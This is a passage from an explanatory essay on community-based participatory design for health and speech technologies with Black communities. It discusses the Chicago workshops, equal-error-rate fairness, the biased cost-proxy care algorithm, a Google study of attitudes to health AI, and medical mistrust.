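The focus groups in the cancer recovery study could object to the reading list, but by then specialists had written the program and researchers had decided that a voice assistant would deliver it. Harrington wants people involved before anyone makes those decisions. In her method, community-based participatory design, a community helps define the problem, plan the project and decide what happens to the results. Tran summarized it as designing with users and not just for them.

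### Two series of workshops in Chicago

In *Deconstructing Community-Based Collaborative Design*, Harrington, Erete and Piper reexamined two series of workshops in Chicago. Much of the paper describes what people told them was wrong.

The first series, on health, took place at a residential center for older people in a mostly Black neighborhood. Team members volunteered there for several months beforehand, distributing food and attending community meetings. They then planned the workshops with the center's Resident Service Coordinator. Thirteen residents aged 65 to 79 took part, all with incomes below $20,000 a year. The residents met five times in five weeks, for about two hours each time, and the researchers paid them for every session.

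Residents first made collages about health and photographed things where they lived that affected it. They then phrased the problems as "How might we" questions, brainstormed answers and mocked up their ideas on paper. The researchers revised the activities each week after hearing residents' feedback.

The researchers, who had a federal science grant, chose the subject of tools for looking after one's health, but the 13 residents decided what counted as a health problem. They talked about safer neighborhoods, better-maintained buildings, easier access to fresh food and a better way of communicating with medical staff. One of their mock-ups was a petition to the housing authority. A company testing a health app with the same residents would have learned whether they could use it, but not that they wanted these changes.

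The workshop format also caused problems. Designers often ask for "blue-sky" ideas, which ignore cost and other constraints, but residents who had never been able to ignore cost saw little use in them. Some found the markers and colored pencils insulting, and one compared the session to fifth graders filling in coloring books. Others remembered when Northwestern University, which was now running the workshops, studied Black people who couldn't get medical help there. Residents also held back complaints about mold in the carpets and similar issues because they feared management would not renew their leases. Better materials won't remove that fear, because a workshop in the building where people live is easy to attend but also close to the landlord.

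The second series dealt with city technology, such as public wifi and monitoring systems. This time community leaders helped write the research questions and agreed in advance on what each side would receive. They also made up about half of the small-group leaders. Fifty-five residents came to two three-hour workshops, where they marked their neighborhood's strengths, problems and gaps in technology on large maps. They were better off than the first group, with an average household income of $60,000 to $69,000 among those who reported it. Some suspicion remained despite the shared control. One woman, noticing that DePaul University was present, said that this was a research project for the university and that it "don't sit good in my heart."

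### What the community keeps

People in both workshop series had seen researchers collect data and disappear, which Harrington and her co-authors call research abandonment. After the health workshops, the team gave residents a one-page summary with a list of local health resources, and the lead researcher kept working with them to choose future topics. After the technology workshops, the researchers produced a flyer, a white paper and a presentation, and put interested residents in touch with city officials. Erete also used the findings to argue for an annual grant for small, community-led nonprofits, and now sits on the board of its grant committee. The grant is probably the most valuable of these results because it gives local groups money for work that doesn't depend on a university.

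The researchers recommend judging an idea by whether the community can keep it going without them, even if it involves no technology. They also suggest paying residents on the same basis as other designers. These recommendations are sensible but expensive, and hard to reconcile with grants from agencies that want new computing research. There is also little evidence yet of practical benefits to residents. Members of the health group felt more ownership of their health and more able to change things in the neighborhood, but the paper doesn't report any repairs to the building.

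A toolkit could let communities run such sessions with less help. According to SXSW EDU's *Building Utopia*, Building Utopia is a card deck and guidebook for imagining a world in which Black people thrive, and its makers want to "redistribute design power" to communities. *Radical Futures* (Bray, Harrington and colleagues, 2022) presents a similar Afrofuturist toolkit for community-led design projects. *Afrofuturist Design Toolkit-Bray*, a set of reading notes on that paper, describes four online brainstorming meetings led by community design experts, followed by 27 interviews about how designers would use the toolkit. The interviews can show how designers expected to use it, but not whether residents would benefit.

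The cards also call for the kind of unconstrained ideas that residents in Chicago had complained about, because they invite people to imagine utopia. They may suit people who enjoy speculation and have time for it. Having the cards also doesn't guarantee that a community is involved. In *Lab 01*, a course assignment, students use the decks to design possible future computer interfaces for their own final projects.

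### Equal error rates

A more common approach to fairness in AI is to compare a system's mistakes across groups. For example, if software that picks out patients for extra care misses 10 of every 100 white patients who need it and 30 of every 100 Black patients who need it, its false negative rates are 10 percent and 30 percent. By one widely used definition, the software is fair only if those rates are equal. Anyone with the records can calculate the rates, and can do so again whenever the software changes.

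Obermeyer and colleagues studied software of this type in 2019. Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington (2026) summarize the result in *Promise or Peril?*, writing that the algorithm missed more than half of the Black patients it should have flagged for additional care. Its designers had used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's need for care. Black patients face more barriers to getting care, so health systems spend less on them, and the algorithm treated low spending as a sign of low need.

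Two equally ill patients can have very different costs. One might see several specialists and cost $12,000 a year, while the other can't get time off for appointments and costs $5,000. The algorithm would rank the first as needier. An auditor who checked only whether it predicted costs correctly would find nothing wrong, since the second patient does cost less. The auditor would have to compare the predictions with how ill the patients are to see the bias.

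A design workshop would probably not have found this error, because patients the algorithm didn't select couldn't have known how many equally sick white patients it had selected. But the error began with a decision about what to predict. People who had gone without care because they couldn't afford it could have explained why cost was a poor measure, if someone had shown them the plan. Harrington's method is more useful at that earlier stage, when designers are still deciding what the software is for.

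Equal error rates can also be a poor goal on their own. A company could close the gap that Koenecke and colleagues found in speech recognition by making its software worse for white speakers, which would help nobody.

### Fair, inclusive and representative

For *Envisioning Equitable Speech Technologies for Black Older Adults*, Brewer, Harrington and Heldreth (2023) held design workshops and interviews with 16 Black older adults to explore what else people might want from a fair voice assistant. Participants imagined voice technologies built with a better understanding of their culture. The researchers found tensions between the goals of making such technology fair, inclusive and representative.

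A device could meet some of these goals but not others. Suppose that a fair device makes as few mistakes with Black speakers as with white ones, an inclusive device lets people talk as they normally do, without the code-switching that Harrington and colleagues observed, and a representative device reflects its users' culture in its speech and the information it provides. A device could recognize every word of AAVE and still sound like a white newsreader, which would be fair but not very representative, while another could answer in AAVE but get a third of its owner's words wrong.

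Combining the goals doesn't remove the difficulty, because Black Americans don't all talk alike. A device that imitates one way of speaking may sound familiar to some users and like a caricature to others. Brewer and colleagues question how, and whether, researchers can model cultural representation with large language models. A current model can imitate many dialects passably, but error rates don't measure whether anyone wants to hear the imitation. A company has to ask people to find that out, and they may disagree.

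### A Google study of health AI

Parker and colleagues, all three of whom list Google Research as their affiliation, asked about AI in health more generally. In June and July 2024, 18 Black adults in a southeastern US city completed a survey, and 16 of them then took part in workshops. In the first workshop, participants learned how bias can get into AI and watched videos of a mental health chatbot and of software that detects pain from people's faces. In the second, they discussed the group's survey results and used stickers to mark what encouraged, concerned, surprised or confused them.

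The table sets some of their answers, in percent, beside those of much larger national samples.

| Survey answer | Participants | National |
|---|---|---|
| AI in health will lead to better outcomes for patients | 61 | 38 |
| AI in health could move too fast, before people understand the risks | 61 | 75 |
| Racial bias in care is a major problem | 83 | 35 |
| More use of AI would probably or definitely reduce that bias | 78 | 44 |
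| Would want AI in their own skin cancer screening | 83 | 65 |

With only 18 participants, each person accounts for almost six percentage points, and the researchers rightly drew no statistical conclusions. The recruitment rules also explain some of the differences from the national figures. Participants had to be interested in racial equity in health, so it is not surprising that 15 of the 18 called bias a major problem. They also had to have either some familiarity with AI or a background in health work, and all but one had already used AI. The national figures on AI date from 2022, when far fewer people had tried a chatbot.

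Participants had previously agreed to hear from Google about research, so they were probably more comfortable with technology, and with Google, than most people. They were also young, with six aged 18 to 24 and eight aged 35 to 44, so the study can't show how the older people in Harrington's earlier work feel about health AI.

There is little sign that Google softened the conclusions, though it employs the researchers, sells AI and would presumably welcome an optimistic finding. The researchers discuss harms at length and ask whether some tools should exist at all. Google's influence is easier to see in the study's setup, where the researchers chose the subject and the videos, and participants responded to them. This is a weaker form of participation than the 2019 paper recommends. The researchers do not report that any Google product changed as a result of the study.

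### AI as armor

The participants' experiences with doctors help explain their hopes for AI. One man arrived by ambulance, unable to move his leg, and was asked whether he was faking. An MRI then showed a damaged disc in his back, and he waited about four hours for pain medicine. Another participant liked the idea of having "something to check the doc." A woman suggested that AI could follow up on whether a patient had received the care they needed.

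Parker and colleagues call this AI as armor, meaning that patients would use it to protect themselves from biased care while slower reforms of the health system go on. The idea is appealing and quite different from the usual promises of speed and lower costs. Its weakness is that some participants trusted AI because it isn't a person, although the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was biased too. One participant called AI "race-less," and another expected it not to discriminate against him, even after the workshop on biased data.

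One man in the group expected programmers to pass on their prejudices about Black people's pain to the software. A woman pointed out that even if the software detected her pain correctly, she would still depend on the staff to give her medicine. Such a tool would therefore need low error rates for Black patients, and someone would need the authority to act when its results contradicted the doctor's judgment.

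### Harm, reliance and when not to build

The researchers group the harms that participants feared as intended, unintended or inevitable. Intended harms come from people who use AI to hurt others. Unintended harms come from well-meant tools that fail, such as a chatbot that doesn't notice a user is in distress. Inevitable harms can't be prevented by any legal, technical or social measure, and participants expected some of these because flawed people make AI. Laws and better engineering may reduce the first two kinds. Parker and colleagues ask whether anyone should build a technology if its harms are inevitable.

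Whether to build an AI system should depend on how its harm would compare with what patients suffer now, and on who would suffer it. The fact that some harm is inevitable doesn't settle the question, because doctors will inevitably make mistakes too. The researchers accept that builders have to weigh harms against benefits. The case against building is strongest where something simpler would work, as the Chicago residents seem to have thought when they drew up a petition.

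The paper also introduces the idea of "harmful reliance" on AI, which has four conditions:

1. Disadvantaged groups use a digital health tool more than better-off groups do.
2. The tool harms their well-being.
3. It works less well than traditional health care.
4. Traditional care is easier to get, more widely used or more effective among the better off.

Harrington's four-claim argument is about people who lose out by not using technology, whereas here people lose out by using it. If thousands of poor Black patients sign up for a company's therapy chatbot, the company can't conclude that it has reduced a health gap until it finds out what happened to them.

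A chatbot that helps people slightly doesn't meet the second condition, but it could still widen the gap if it kept them from a therapist who would have helped more. If they were never going to see a therapist, the same chatbot could narrow the gap. One participant thought people should use such tools together with therapy, so her lack of health insurance was an obstacle to using them. Uptake figures alone can't distinguish these cases, so researchers would need to know what care people would otherwise have had.

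### Optimism and mistrust

Parker and colleagues raise the objection that participants may have been hopeful because they didn't know enough about the harm AI already does or the corporate interests behind it, and that longer workshops might have changed their minds. They reply that this objection risks putting scholars' views above everyone else's. They regard cautious optimism as a legitimate position, and want designers to treat participants' ideas both as possible products and as descriptions of the future participants hope for.

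This reply works better for hopes than for factual beliefs. The belief that software can't discriminate is a mistake that a researcher could correct, while the wish for a fair diagnosis isn't a mistake at all. A designer can respect people who hold that belief without building on it. Designers can take their goals from participants and still test whether a tool would achieve them.

People with less reason to trust medicine may be less hopeful about health AI. Baseman and colleagues interviewed people with diabetes about medical mistrust, the belief that doctors or health institutions are acting against one's interests. The interviews took place at two publicly subsidized apartment buildings in a Southern city, which mainly house Black older adults with low incomes. Mistrust is stronger than a lack of trust, and the researchers consider it a rational way for people to protect themselves. From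 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis in the Tuskegee study, even after penicillin became widely available. Hospitals were still legally segregated when almost all of the interviewees were children. In the interviews, people expressed skepticism about doctors' financial motives and questioned the intentions behind health AI.

The effect of such mistrust on people's views of AI is hard to predict. A man in the Google study thought that Black people were more willing to trust a "faceless, nameless" system than white doctors. But an earlier study by Lee and Rich, which both papers cite, found that Black participants who mistrusted medical staff saw health AI as equally untrustworthy. During their work at the two buildings, Baseman and colleagues noticed that medical mistrust sometimes made people use health technology more, because the technology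 let them look after themselves, though distrust of the institutions that made it also affected their use of it.

They don't want designers to make reducing mistrust a goal, and software that recognizes diabetic foot ulcers is a good example of why. It performs worse on people of color, so a patient who doubts a negative result may get the foot examined in time. Mistrust can also be harmful when a treatment works, as with hesitancy over COVID-19 vaccines. Publishing a tool's error rates for different groups would give patients better evidence than the maker's reputation, although they would still have to believe the figures.

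### Whether the designs work

Researchers have rarely tested whether designing with Black communities improves health. *Equity-Oriented Design Processes and Evaluation of Digital Health Technologies for Black Communities* (Senior, Bascon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies that used a design method to develop such technologies. Eleven didn't describe how they evaluated the design. Most of the others looked at whether people found the product usable, practical or acceptable. Only two considered algorithmic bias.

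Two of the 34 studies used Afrofuturism. One proposed a hoodie with biometric sensors to protect Black wearers in moments of distress, apparently without involving any participants directly, and neither study evaluated the design it produced. The reviewers still want more Afrofuturist and other explicitly Black-centered methods in health, and they want projects to measure equity from the start. The recommendation to measure equity currently has more evidence behind it, because without such measures nobody can tell whether using more of these methods is a good idea.

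Only one study in the review measured changes in health. It tested a culturally tailored app with a wireless blood pressure monitor, in a project involving 45 African American participants. Senior and colleagues list it as a single-arm pilot, meaning it had no comparison group. If blood pressure fell, the monitor alone or the extra attention from researchers could have been responsible. Researchers would have to give a second group the same monitor with an ordinary app and compare the results to find out whether community involvement made the difference.
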